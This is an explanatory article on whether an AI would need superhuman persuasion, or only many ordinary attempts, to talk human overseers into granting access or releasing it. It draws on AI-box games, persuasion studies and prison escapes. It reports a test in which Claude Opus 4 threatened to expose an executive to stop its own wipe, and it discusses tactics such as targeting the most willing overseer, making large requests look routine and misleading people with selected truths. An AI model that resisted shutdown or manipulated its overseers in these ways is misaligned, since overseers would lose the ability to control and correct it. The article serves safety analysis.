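# Would an AI need superhuman persuasion to talk its way past human overseers, or only many attempts?

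## The question and where it comes from

Companies that run advanced AI systems limit what those systems can do, and they employ people who can relax the limits. Since the late 1990s, people who worry about such systems have argued over whether an AI could escape its limits just by talking to those employees. Some think this would take more persuasive skill than any human has. Others think ordinary manipulation would be enough, because the AI could approach many people, many times, and would need only one to agree.

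### Overseers and what they can grant

An overseer is a person whose job includes watching an AI system or deciding what it may do or have access to, though few of these people have "overseer" as a job title. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little step-by-step direction. If a company uses one to maintain its software, the overseers include the engineer who reads the record of what the agent did overnight, the administrator who issues its passwords, and the manager who can let it work on the live product instead of a test copy.

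Human overseers can give an AI agent access to resources such as a database or an internet connection. They can also permit an action that the rules would otherwise block, or lift a standing restriction, for instance by switching off a monitoring program that slows the work down. Most requests are routine. For example, an agent asks for software it lacks, and the overseer checks that the request makes sense and approves it. An organisation that refused every request would get little use from the agent, so the overseer has to tell reasonable requests from unreasonable ones, often relying on what the agent has told her.

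A control protocol is a set of rules for what an AI may do, who checks it and who must approve exceptions. A short one might let the agent edit test code freely, require a second engineer to read every change to the live product, and leave decisions about internet access to the head of security. Software can enforce many of these rules, and an AI can't talk a program out of blocking a connection, but it can persuade the people who are able to change the program or approve exceptions.

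An AI system normally asks for things because its task requires them. The worry is about a system that has picked up aims its developers did not intend. Such a system would have reason to seek more access and fewer checks, because access helps with almost any aim and a system that its operators have shut down achieves nothing. According to The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in a 2025 book that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would probably need people's cooperation at first.

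The same article describes a test of Claude Opus 4, a chatbot made by Anthropic. The testers told it that its servers would be wiped that afternoon, and gave it a fake email system containing planted evidence of an executive's affair. The chatbot threatened to expose the executive unless he cancelled the wipe. The testers had designed the situation to tempt it, and the executive was fictional. The test therefore bears on whether an existing system might pressure a person for its own ends, but it can't show whether the pressure would work.

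### Persuasion, attempts and the size of a request

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. This broad definition includes plenty that is harmless. For example, an agent that gets a database by truthfully explaining why it needs one has persuaded someone.

Manipulation is persuasion that works by misleading people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons. The blackmail threat in the Claude test is manipulative because it exploits the executive's fear and gives him no reason to think the wipe is a mistake. Manipulation doesn't require lying. The 2026 essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* tentatively suggests that an AI could often mislead people just by choosing which true things to mention. An overseer who sees only the favourable evidence may have no way to tell this from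 honest advice.

An attempt is one occasion when the AI tries to get one overseer to grant a request. A conversation with one engineer about one password is a single attempt, however many messages it takes. If the AI then makes the same request to a second engineer, or goes back to the first one a week later, that is another attempt.

The size of a request is how far it departs from what the overseer would normally grant, which depends on the setting as much as on the thing requested. Internet access is a small request from an agent whose job is to search the web, but a very large one from a system that its developers keep offline because they think it may be dangerous. People on both sides often make claims about how much skill an AI would need without specifying the size of the request, which leaves those claims incomplete.

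*Powerful misaligned AIs* predicts that very capable AIs will get most people to do something "slightly crazy". Its example is a politician who comes to distrust a loyal, longtime adviser because of evidence an AI supplied. According to the paper, AIs probably won't convince anyone that one plus one is three, and they probably wouldn't need to.

### Early history

In 1998, before any AI could hold a conversation, Billy Brown, a contributor to an online mailing list, listed reasons why nobody could contain a superintelligence. The first few concerned software, since no one had ever written a perfectly secure program. He then argued that nobody can find out what an AI is like without talking to it, and that once people talk to it, it can persuade or bribe someone to let it out. He also expected the AI to argue in court that it was a person held as a slave, and to win over reporters. Brown said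 he had thought of all this in fifteen minutes, and asked what something vastly more intelligent would come up with.

Atkins (1998), in *Singularity*, a reply on the same list, thought this far-fetched. He imagined a corporation that builds such an AI to beat its rivals and keeps it in a physically secure room, cut off from the internet and all other computers, with very strict procedures for the humans who deal with it. He wrote that this should hold, barring a silly plot device of the kind found on television. Brown's AI can work on reporters, lawyers and staff and needs to persuade only a single "someone", while Atkins's AI faces a few people bound by those procedures.

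Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at a small nonprofit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the question its best-known form four years later. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) presents a dialogue that he evidently thought his readers had heard before. One speaker proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware with a single channel of communication to its programmers. The other replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, one beyond the human level, would make the programmers want to release it. Such an AI could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal, the second speaker says, adding that "Humans are not secure". The first insists that he can always say no.

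The second speaker then offers to settle it with what became known as the AI-box game, a role-play in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another, the gatekeeper, into releasing it. Yudkowsky had already played the AI twice by then, and The Spectator reports that at least two of his gatekeepers released the AI.

The rules that Yudkowsky wrote up after those first games strongly influenced the later debate because of what they left out. They give a single gatekeeper sole power to release the AI, along with the recognised right to use it, and they rule out committees. Yudkowsky noted that a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone if security were lax enough, but he wanted to test whether a mind could overcome a person who was determined to refuse. The page also lists variants that others might try. In one, which is close to the modern workplace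 version of the problem, several gatekeepers can each free the AI, the AI can talk to any of them in secret, and whoever it approaches may report the conversation to the rest.

Yudkowsky claimed that superhuman ability would be sufficient. His janitor remark suggests that he did not think it necessary where persuading the weakest person in the building would be enough. The view that only a superhuman persuader could succeed relies on the other speaker in his dialogue, who claims to always be able to say no. If that speaker is right about every human persuader, an AI would have to be more persuasive than any human before the overseers needed to worry.

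In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world, and calls them superpowers. One is social manipulation, and others include hacking and strategic planning. He says an AI could use social manipulation to recruit human helpers, get gatekeepers to release it, and sway whole states and organisations. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary written for an online reading group, points out that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. This is a much higher standard than being more persuasive than the most persuasive human.

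Bostrom largely agrees with Yudkowsky on confinement. Disconnecting an AI from the internet does not make it safe if people still talk to it. Its owners can restrict its replies, in the extreme to yes or no, but the AI then loses much of its usefulness.

Yet *Superintelligence* also contains the opposing view. In one of its takeover scenarios, which Bostrom borrows from Yudkowsky, the AI must find one person on the internet who will follow simple instructions. Bostrom comments that this step needs no more than human intelligence, and that people all over the world use the skills involved every day. A stranger on the internet is much easier to persuade, though, than an overseer who has instructions to refuse and some reason to be suspicious.

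The more recent essay *levels of superpersuasion* argues that intelligence alone is probably not enough to achieve arbitrary results through a single text or audio channel. It compares this to a chess program that is far better than any human but loses to a mediocre player when limited to half its pieces. If that is right, a determined gatekeeper might hold out even against a superhuman AI.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues instead that an AI would not need such a feat to gain political power on the scale of a nation. Ambitious humans have seized such power before, it argues, so an AI could back many human allies, accept that most will fail, and concentrate on the few who make progress. It adds that some people already act on behalf of chatbots in ways that harm themselves. The essay responds to a sceptical friend who had objected that society, unlike a computer, notices an attack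 and pushes back.

The same reasoning applies fairly easily to a company's staff. The AI could look for the most willing overseer instead of trying to persuade the most resolute one. Soares told The Spectator that some humans would "gleefully" hand an AI the tools to do harm, and such people would need little persuading. Still, *Slightly-Super Persuasion* and *Powerful misaligned AIs* both concern extremely capable systems. The claim that ordinary manipulation would be enough goes further than either of them.

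### The two views, and why the choice between them matters

The strongest argument that only superhuman persuasion would work starts with an overseer who knows the rule and why it exists. She doesn't need to be clever to keep it, because she only has to refuse. Human persuaders seldom get trained people to do something they know is dangerous and forbidden, and each failed attempt risks alerting the whole staff. On this view, an AI would have to persuade better than the best human could in the same conversation to have any real prospect of success with a large request.

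The argument that many ordinary attempts would be enough is based on the whole organisation rather than any one overseer. In a large company, many people can grant an AI's requests, and they talk with AI systems all day. On any given day, a few of them are tired, sympathetic or sure that a particular exception is harmless. Even if each attempt is very likely to fail, an AI that loses little by failing can keep trying until one succeeds.

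The answer determines when the danger begins. If an AI needs superhuman skill, the danger begins when AI systems reach that level, and developers can watch for it by measuring how persuasive their systems are. Systems may already be near or past that level, at least for some kinds of conversation. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, reports experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded expert humans in text, though the topics were policy opinions and charitable giving, not workplace rules. If many ordinary attempts are enough, the danger begins as soon as an AI with aims of its own talks with a large enough staff, and testing its skill against one person at a time would give little warning.

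The answer also affects which safeguards are worth adopting. If the AI is more persuasive than any human, briefing the overseers more thoroughly would accomplish little, and the developer would have to restrict who talks to the AI and what it can say to them. If the AI relies on ordinary skill and many tries, it matters more how many people can grant a given request on their own authority, how often the AI can ask, and whether an overseer who turns down a strange request tells anyone about it.

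## What would count as superhuman persuasion

Whether an AI would need superhuman persuasion depends on what the phrase means, and writers on AI use it for very different abilities. Clark used the headline "Superpersuasion" for the experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded expert humans. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) presents DeepDebater, a program that researches and argues full rounds of competitive debate. Other people take similar terms to mean mind control. A prediction that AI will soon reach superhuman persuasion could therefore be already true or extremely unlikely, depending on what the person making it means.

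A workable definition of superhuman persuasion is persuading someone better than the best human persuaders could in the same conversation with the same person. This definition specifies four things that looser uses of the term leave open: whom the AI has to beat, how much contact it has with the person, what it has to get the person to do, and what it may use besides words.

### Whom the AI has to beat

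OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a set of rules for handling catastrophic risks, set two very different bars for highly persuasive AI. It graded a model's persuasiveness as low, medium, high or critical. High meant matching a "country-wide change agent", which presumably describes a very influential human. The framework used the word "superhuman" only for the critical level, where a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest, something no human persuader has ever been able to do.

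OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, a 2025 report on tests of one model, set a much lower bar. The testers took posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. Human graders scored replies by AI models and by Reddit users for persuasiveness. Three OpenAI models each beat a randomly chosen human reply about 80 to 90 percent of the time, and the company reserved "clear superhuman performance" for results far above 95 percent. A model could pass that test and still lose to the best writers on the forum, who produce only a small share of the replies. The graders also weren't the people whose opinions the replies were meant to change. OpenAI later announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, for instance by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning.

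Beating the best human falls between those two bars, and the experiments behind Clark's headline come closest to testing it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with randomly recruited people, the top performers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI beat the debaters, but its lead over them was only a little more than half its lead over the random recruits, so the choice of opponent matters a lot. In the main analysis, no individual human had a larger estimated effect than the AI.

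The persuaders in those experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, and the researchers acknowledge that someone the audience already knows and trusts might do better. The best human persuader for a particular overseer may be a colleague she has worked with for ten years, so an AI could be more persuasive than a world-champion debater and still persuade her less than that colleague would.

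The best persuader also differs from one listener to the next. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post by a contributor to a scenario about the near future of AI, argues that someone who would have resisted Steve Jobs would have been won over by somebody else, perhaps a favourite writer. It adds that a superintelligent AI could at least combine the talents of all the most persuasive humans. Such an AI might be no better at persuading any one overseer than the human best suited to her, and so fail the definition, even though no single human could match its results across a hundred overseers.

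The post predicts that AI will go further than this. It places Bill Clinton's charm and Usain Bolt's speed at the far end of a bell curve, and argues that the size of the human population determines how far out that end lies. If charisma had a natural limit near Clinton's level, many charming people would cluster just below it and nobody would stand out. This makes it unlikely that the most charismatic human is exactly at the limit, but it doesn't show how much higher the limit is, or how much extra charisma would help against someone who only has to refuse. In some contests, extra skill doesn't help against a careful opponent. Even a child who plays tic-tac-toe carefully can force a draw against anyone. The post predicts modest gains, perhaps one to three steps beyond Jobs, and says these shouldn't be confused with a power to hypnotise everyone.

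### Contact, outcome and resources

Some standards don't compare models with humans. Google DeepMind's (2025) threshold for harmful manipulation covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model". A model of ordinary persuasive skill could conceivably cross that threshold if it had enough contact with its targets.

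Prior contact can affect persuasion in a workplace too. Suppose an agent has helped an engineer every day since January, and in December it asks for access that she would refuse a stranger. If she agrees, it may be more because of the eleven months of useful work than because of anything the agent wrote in December. To find out whether the agent's skill was superhuman, one would have to compare it with a human persuader who had also spent eleven months helping her.

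Persuasion can mean anything from slightly changing someone's opinion to getting them to do something they had firmly decided against. In Hackenburg and colleagues' donation test, people gave from a £1 bonus, and the researchers caution that the results may differ when more is at stake. An AI could be the world's best persuader on housing policy but no better than a human at getting a security administrator to break a rule she believes in.

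*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult convincing a child to act against the child's own interests, which is a large request. An overseer could well be like the child in failing to foresee where a technical change would lead. But children sometimes keep to a simple rule, such as never getting into a stranger's car, against adults who can out-argue them on everything else. The comparison therefore makes it plausible that a superhuman AI could mislead an overseer about consequences, but gives less reason to think the AI could talk her out of a rule she follows without weighing the consequences each time.

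An AI can also have advantages in a conversation that have little to do with choosing better words. According to *Artificial Influence* (2023), AI systems don't tire, often cost less than people, and have no reputation to protect. They can also draft many replies and send whichever seems most likely to work, which the paper likens to having a team of speechwriters. To isolate skill, a comparison should give the human the same time, money and information as the AI, and let each think and write at their own speed.

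### A ladder of levels

The essay that compared a confined AI to a chess program with half its pieces also ranks persuasive ability from weakest to strongest:

| Level | What the AI could do |
|---|---|
| Subhuman | Persuade people of some things, but less well than someone they know or a reasonably good salesperson |
| Ordinary human | Match an acquaintance who really wants something, or the best salesperson at the local car dealership |
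| Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history, and get someone to devote their life to a new cause |
| Super-numerous or super-personalised | Do the same with a great many people, choosing what will work best on each |
| Truly hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible |
| Arbitrary control | Make a person do anything the human body is capable of |

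The author thinks AI has already reached the lowest level, and would be surprised if anything beyond the super-numerous level were possible.

Some of the doubts apply well below that level. Charismatic leaders, the essay suggests, owe a lot to their circumstances. Rasputin gained his hold over the Russian royal couple largely because they believed he could heal their son, and other leaders had posters on every street corner, which an AI in a confined setting would lack. To become super-numerous, an AI would also need access to large numbers of people, which its owners could deny it. Advertisers and religions already tailor their messages to different groups, so the author doubts that tailoring them to individuals would add much. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* concedes that adults are hard to convert because they already hold competing beliefs, and that religions have grown mostly through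 births, conquest and adoption. It still argues that an AI would have an easier time than a human cult leader, because people would more readily accept a god that actually answers prayers.

On the hypnotic level, the ladder's author notes that human hypnotists need a suggestible subject in the right setting and can't make people do certain things, such as harm themselves. Hypnosis may even consist of people playing along. If so, it isn't a basis for something stronger. Similarly, selling a car to someone who doesn't want one is close to impossible, not just slightly harder than selling it to someone who does.

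Arbitrary control would require the AI to work out which state of a particular brain produces a particular action, and then to bring about that state using only text or sound. The brain may be as chaotic as the weather, in which case nobody could predict the effect of a sentence for more than a moment. A conversation may also carry too little information for the AI to learn the brain's state or to set it. Two computers can show identical screens while one runs Windows and the other Linux, and an attack that works on one will generally fail on the other. Scientists have triggered seizures in rats by activating chosen neurons, but they had to insert proteins into the rats' brains and shine light directly on the tissue.

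These are analogies, and a believer in superintelligence can reply that it would find methods we haven't thought of. But the top two levels may not matter much for overseers. A manager who lets an agent work on the live product already approves such work every few weeks, so the AI doesn't need anything like hypnosis to get her approval. It only has to convince her that this case is like the others. That could still take great skill, though of a familiar kind, if the case is glaringly different.

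### Skill, reach and three hard cases

The definition of superhuman persuasion should set a threshold above the charismatic leader. But the next level on the ladder adds only more people and more tailoring, so an AI could get there without being better than a great human persuader in a single conversation. The ladder combines two quantities worth separating. Skill per conversation is how likely the AI is to get what it asks for from one person in one conversation. Reach is how many people it can talk to, and how often.

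An AI can be very persuasive but reach few people, or the reverse. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even a very persuasive AI can't persuade people it can't contact, and that logins and identity checks already control access to many channels. They add that in mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. Inside a company, the employer largely decides the AI's reach by choosing which staff work with it.

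An AI with the persuasive skill of an average person could talk to 10,000 people at once. A person holding eight such conversations a day would need 1,250 working days, or about five years. No human could do in an afternoon what this AI does, but each of the 10,000 people would find it an unremarkable persuader, so by the definition above it has ordinary skill and enormous reach. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated a model of roughly this kind as only medium risk, although it compared the effect to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". The comparison fits, because 1,250 people could hold the same conversations in a day.

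Speed is harder to classify. Suppose an AI persuades better than any human only because it writes faster, which is roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found when they held their AI to human speed and message length and its lead disappeared. This AI is superhuman if "the same conversation" means the same fifteen minutes in the same chat window, but only as good as an expert if it means the same number of words. Comparing over equal time fits the overseer's situation better, since a real AI has no reason to slow down. People also treat quick thinking as part of a human debater's skill. However, the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed the humans compared with settings where they could paste in prepared answers. A team of experts with a library of such answers might narrow the gap.

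Speed can also work the same way as reach. One explanation the researchers offer is that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to hit on the argument that convinces a particular listener. In that case, a fast conversation amounts to many small attempts within a quarter of an hour. They also suggest that each claim might add a little to the effect, or that a large number of arguments might make a case look strong. Their data can't separate these explanations.

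The last case is an AI that succeeds by paying. This is persuasion in the broad sense, but any human with the same money could have made the same offer, so it doesn't show superhuman skill. The blackmail threat in the Claude test is similar, because its force came from the emails, and a clumsy human who had read them could have made it too. The ladder's author sees this as a disadvantage for AI, since people often persuade by giving something in return, and intelligence alone doesn't supply money or status. Many arguments about superpersuasion go wrong because one person means only talk while the other includes bribery, blackmail and deception.

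Giving the human the same amount of money removes money from the comparison, but the number of conversations is harder to remove. If an average persuader won over one overseer in 10,000, someone who counts reach as part of persuasive ability could conclude that it took a superhuman ability, while someone who counts only skill per conversation would conclude that ordinary persuasion was enough. They would agree about what happened, and to that extent the two views differ only over whether scale is part of persuasive ability.

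Settling on a definition still leaves a disagreement about whether a persuader of ordinary skill has any chance of getting a large request past an overseer who intends to refuse. If the chance is effectively zero, 10,000 conversations are no more likely to succeed than one.

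## The argument that only superhuman skill would be enough

The view that an AI would need superhuman persuasion is easiest to test when someone writes it out as premises and a conclusion:

1. Overseers know what they are guarding, and they intend to refuse any large request from it.
2. Persuaders of human skill almost never move people like that.
3. Institutions already hold skilled human manipulators. Prisons hold a great many, and very few of them talk their way out.
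4. So only a persuader beyond the human range could get a large request past such overseers.

If the argument is right, an AI would need superhuman skill to talk its way past human overseers, but even that might not be enough. Some of the argument's best-known defenders doubt that any amount of skill would be enough.

The argument applies only to requests that the overseer recognises as large. An engineer who approves thirty requests a week from a coding agent may not think of himself as guarding anything. If the AI can make a large request look routine to him, the premise about resolve is false.

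### The case for stubbornness

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not compose ten words that would make him kill himself, because words don't work that way. In a reply to Yudkowsky, Caplan (2016) agreed that an AI with almost any goal would try to convince its programmers that it was friendly and hide its real thoughts from them, but he saw no reason to expect AI to improve very rapidly or pull far ahead of people. If he is right, people would presumably spend a long time dealing with persuaders of roughly human ability before they met stronger ones. Ten years later, AI systems were out-arguing champion debaters, so that period may be short.

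Caplan's example combines about the largest request anyone could make with almost no time to make it. An overseer may read thousands of words from an agent in a year, and the agent needs only a password from her. Few people would dispute that some requests are too large for any ten-word message to succeed, but it doesn't follow that asking for a password is one of them.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a related case in a conference talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), which attacks Bostrom's book of the same name. He asks how Stephen Hawking would get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could model the cat's behaviour, or even give up physics and spend his career studying what motivates cats, but the cat would still stay out if it didn't want to go in. Cegłowski chose Hawking because he, like an AI on a server, would have to get his way without physical force. He adds that a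 mind far more intelligent than ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

But the cat is a poor stand-in for an overseer. It resists partly because it can't understand what anyone is offering it. An overseer can read, follow an argument and worry about consequences, and a persuader can use each of these abilities.

Cegłowski has a better argument elsewhere in the talk, although he aims it at people who worry about AI. He imagines that visitors in robes and beads come to your door and say a UFO will arrive in two years. You talk to them for an hour and can't find a flaw in their case. He thinks you should still turn them away, because you can see from everything except their argument that they belong to a cult. An overseer can likewise reject an AI's case for its own release without finding the mistake in it, and an unusually brilliant case might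 even make her more suspicious.

This is the strongest point in favour of the skill view, because it explains why greater skill at arguing might achieve so little. Cegłowski, who recommends the policy, calls himself "an incredibly persuadable person" and recalls driving home through the woods after late-night radio shows about aliens, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. But the policy works only if the overseer remembers it while someone is trying hard to make her forget it. The AI-box game is the closest thing to a test of whether people can do this.

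### The AI-box game and its record

Yudkowsky's rules make the gatekeeper's job look easy. The gatekeeper can argue, refuse to argue, be illogical or drop out of character, and wins by not releasing the AI before time runs out, normally after two hours. The person playing the AI can lie freely but can't offer money or make real-world threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count, and neither does a partial concession, such as a limited internet connection that a real AI could exploit. The rule against partial concessions makes winning harder for the AI player than it would be for an AI in a workplace, where such a concession might be enough.

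Other rules favour the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the full time and can't leave to think or consult a friend. The AI player decides what happens inside the story, including the results of any test the gatekeeper runs on the AI. Afterwards, neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

Yudkowsky won both of his 2002 games, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. The gatekeepers would have earned $10 and $20 by refusing to let him out. Yudkowsky (2002) told the mailing list that the second game ran well over time, lasting about four hours. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three of these games, winning the first and losing the other two. In a comment quoted in the encyclopedia article *AI-box experiment*, he says he stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started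 to lose.

The next public record comes from a player called Tuxedage, who lost his first game as the AI. He then wrote stricter rules that barred the gatekeeper from browsing the web during the game or answering every message with a single letter. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, he reported beating a gatekeeper called SoundLogic in 2013. (The other win in the title was a game he played as the gatekeeper.) So many people then challenged him that he took the two highest bidders, at $300 to play and $750 if he won. He lost to both, after two and a half hours and five hours. Two later wins brought his record as the AI to three wins and three losses.

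Before their games, one of the two paying gatekeepers put his chance of losing at 2 percent and the other at less than 1 percent. Both won, but they told Tuxedage afterwards that they had come close to letting him out, and they now thought he would beat an average person 80 or 90 percent of the time. One of them had negotiated a rule change in his favor that let him decide the facts of the fictional world himself. Tuxedage had expected to win both games, yet he wrote in his advice to other players that gatekeepers should win by default, and he called any exception a statistical anomaly.

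Most AI players have kept their winning conversations secret, but pinkgothic published the logs of one, with the gatekeeper's consent, in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015). Pinkgothic had no training in psychology, claimed to be easy to manipulate and bad at arguing, and took part for fun, expecting to lose. The gatekeeper put the chance of an AI win at zero. He planned to run down the clock and kept the AI player busy with questions for most of the session, but he released the AI after two hours and 32 minutes. The agreed limit was two and a half hours, so he could have claimed victory two minutes earlier if he had checked the time.

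*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a more recent game, in which the writer, who uses the name Datawitch, faced a housemate typing from another room. Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to a person of roughly equal ability, but gave in after about four hours, with no money at stake.

Excluding players who published nothing, the AI won eight of these thirteen games. The longest series would outweigh all of them, but nobody documented it properly. According to *AI Boxing (Containment)* on the forum LessWrong, Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached himself, and won many but not all. A commenter on one of Tuxedage's reports described what may be the same series, relying on "extremely fallible memory". The commenter recalled that every gatekeeper gave in except a fundamentalist Christian who thought artificial intelligence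 research was immoral and would not discuss the matter past a certain point. If this is accurate, the only gatekeeper who held out was the one who refused to engage with the arguments, as Cegłowski's policy recommends, but the record is far too thin to support any conclusion.

### How much the game can tell us

Eight wins in thirteen would refute the claim that human persuaders almost never move a resolved person, but there are several reasons not to take the number at face value.

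Gatekeepers' wins may go unreported, because saying no for two hours doesn't make much of a story. Several people who replied to Datawitch said they had won as gatekeepers, one of them "with ease", and one wondered how many such results go unreported. The players also choose each other. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only people who wanted to confine a superhuman AI and who said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. This fits the question he was asking, but it may select people who are overconfident and so badly prepared. People who volunteer to argue with a stranger for an evening probably also enjoy taking strange arguments seriously. One of Tuxedage's readers suspected that this was why gatekeepers lost, and thought the general public would do better. Corwin's series could have helped here, since he approached his subjects instead of waiting for volunteers.

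The secrecy is a bigger problem, because outsiders can't tell a gatekeeper who was really persuaded from one who agreed to lose so that people would take AI risk more seriously. Yudkowsky explained in 2002 that he didn't want everyone reading the transcript and deciding that it wouldn't have worked on them, which is a reasonable worry because a persuader would say something different to each person. A reader of Datawitch's post suggested having a trusted third party read the logs and answer only questions such as whether the gatekeeper was really persuaded.

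Some games have had such a reader. Outsiders read the logs of Tuxedage's win over SoundLogic and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. A reviewer of pinkgothic's game counted it as a real win, with the reservation that the players had agreed beforehand that the gatekeeper's own competent staff had built the AI, which may have made him more inclined to trust it. The two were also old friends who had role-played together for years, and they had to reconstruct part of the conversation from memory. It is also hard to see why someone who had faked his early wins would go on to play two expensive games and lose them.

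The most important objection for real overseers is that the stakes were low. Every gatekeeper knew they were talking to a person and that nothing would happen if they gave in. The gatekeeper who lost the first of Yudkowsky's expensive games later said he had intended not to care about the money, because he was curious about the methods. He didn't think Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious reason outside the game to hold out. Yudkowsky won both games with trivial stakes and one of the three with larger stakes, which fits this view, but the games are too few to rule out much else. For one success in three tries, the standard 95 percent range for the underlying success rate runs from just under 1 percent to about 91 percent.

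Betting offers add a little evidence. After Datawitch's post, one reader offered to play gatekeeper and put up $10,000 against the challenger's $1,000, and a second reader offered similar odds. At those odds, a challenger with a better than one in eleven chance of winning would make money on average. The first reader predicted that nobody would accept. People who could win might still decline, since both Yudkowsky and Tuxedage found the game unpleasant to play. But if human players could reliably beat a motivated gatekeeper, somebody would probably have collected on offers like these.

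The gatekeepers also had to keep talking to the AI, whereas a real overseer can close the window, take a break, or ask a colleague whether the request sounds odd. pinkgothic thought that the losing gatekeeper would do very well in real life for this reason. After a fair amount of thought, SoundLogic no longer agreed with his own decision to release the AI, and described it as a phase that Tuxedage had put him into. A rule that made him wait a day might have prevented the release. Without such a rule, he would have changed his mind too late, because an overseer can't take back access that an AI has already used. However, Datawitch points out that the two-hour limit helps the gatekeeper, who doesn't have to face the AI for eight hours every working day.

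The essay with the ladder of persuasion levels dismisses the games because the gatekeepers knew they were talking to Yudkowsky and not guarding an AI. That is a good reason to doubt that the win rate would carry over to a real workplace, but dismissing the games entirely seems too quick. The gatekeepers had also predicted that nothing a human could type would make them give in, and several of them were wrong, even though they gained nothing by giving in. An overseer's certainty that she can always say no is therefore weak evidence that she can.

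### A man who promised to resist

A looser test, in June 2025, dropped the compulsory conversation. Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events. The writer of its newsletter opened a market on whether its users could persuade him to settle that market as "yes" by the end of the month. He promised to try very hard to settle it as "no", and ruled out only threats of violence and other crimes. A couple of hundred people bet, and many then lobbied him for whichever answer would pay them. He thought at first that they had about a 20 percent chance of persuading him, but he settled it as "yes".

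Much of the persuasion came from about $4,000 in promised donations to charity, although he guessed that half of that money might have gone to charity anyway. He also met one of the most persistent traders in person, liked him, and learned that the man had a side bet with his son. By the last day he was badly short of sleep and found the whole experience stressful.

In some ways, the experiment is closer to a workplace than the AI-box game is. It lasted weeks, he could ignore any message he liked, and the persuaders could offer him things he valued. He also faced people pushing him the other way, as an overseer would if her colleagues knew about the request. But he lost almost nothing by giving in. He had conceded in advance that $10,000 in donations would certainly be enough, and he later said that being completely unpersuadable would have made the exercise pointless. One reader told him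 that the episode mostly showed how low his price was.

That reader has a point. The overseer in the skill argument believes that granting the request would be dangerous, whereas this man thought granting it might do some good. His case shows that someone can sincerely promise in public to resist and still give in to ordinary human effort when nothing terrible follows from breaking the promise. An overseer who has come to see a rule as a formality is in much the same position, but one who still believes in the rule is not.

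### The prison comparison

Prisons seem to have the real stakes, trained staff and enormous numbers of conversations that the games lack. One of Datawitch's readers suggested that prisoners and guards play out the core of the AI-box game a million times a day, and that the prisoners nearly always lose. Another reader replied with examples of escapes, including that of Danelo Cavalcante, a convicted murderer who got out of a Pennsylvania prison in 2023. But Cavalcante escaped by climbing, and testing the comparison requires cases in which prisoners got help from the staff.

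There are many such cases. In 2015 two murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility in New York State with tools supplied by Joyce Mitchell, an employee who supervised prisoners in the tailor shop. She pleaded guilty. A guard who had accepted paintings from Matt and done him favours also pleaded guilty, to a contraband charge, but denied knowing of any escape plan. State investigators found that staff had skipped basic searches and checks for years.

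In 2022 Vicky White, the assistant director of corrections at a county jail in Alabama, drove out of the jail with a prisoner awaiting trial for murder. She told her colleagues she was taking him to a court appointment that didn't exist. The jail's rules required more than one officer to escort him, but she was senior enough that nobody stopped her. She died when the police caught up with them, so it remains unclear how much he had manipulated her and how much of the plan was her own. Smaller favours are more common than escapes. In 2013 federal prosecutors charged 13 officers at Baltimore's main jail with helping a gang smuggle in phones and drugs. Some had sexual relationships with the gang's leader, and some took money.

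None of these prisoners needed superhuman skill. They had months or years of daily contact with the people who helped them, and in the New York and Baltimore cases they asked mostly for things much smaller than release. Mitchell didn't have the power to release anyone, and Matt and Sweat still had to cut their way out. Some prisoners also used bribery and romance, so we can't tell from these cases what talk alone would have achieved. An AI might lack some of these means, though it would have the months of contact.

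Human manipulators can therefore influence prison staff, so the comparison with prisoners holds up better as a claim that they rarely escape. In Byzantine Laser's *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion on a role-playing game's forum, a contributor called Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's suggestion that prisoners are a counterexample to the game. Arenamontanus then explained that a prisoner, unlike the AI in the game, faces a system instead of a single decision-maker, and that the system can punish disloyal guards and check their decisions. Byzantine Laser added that a sympathetic guard in the cell block still has to get the prisoner past another guard at the front door, and that knowing this makes the first guard less likely to try.

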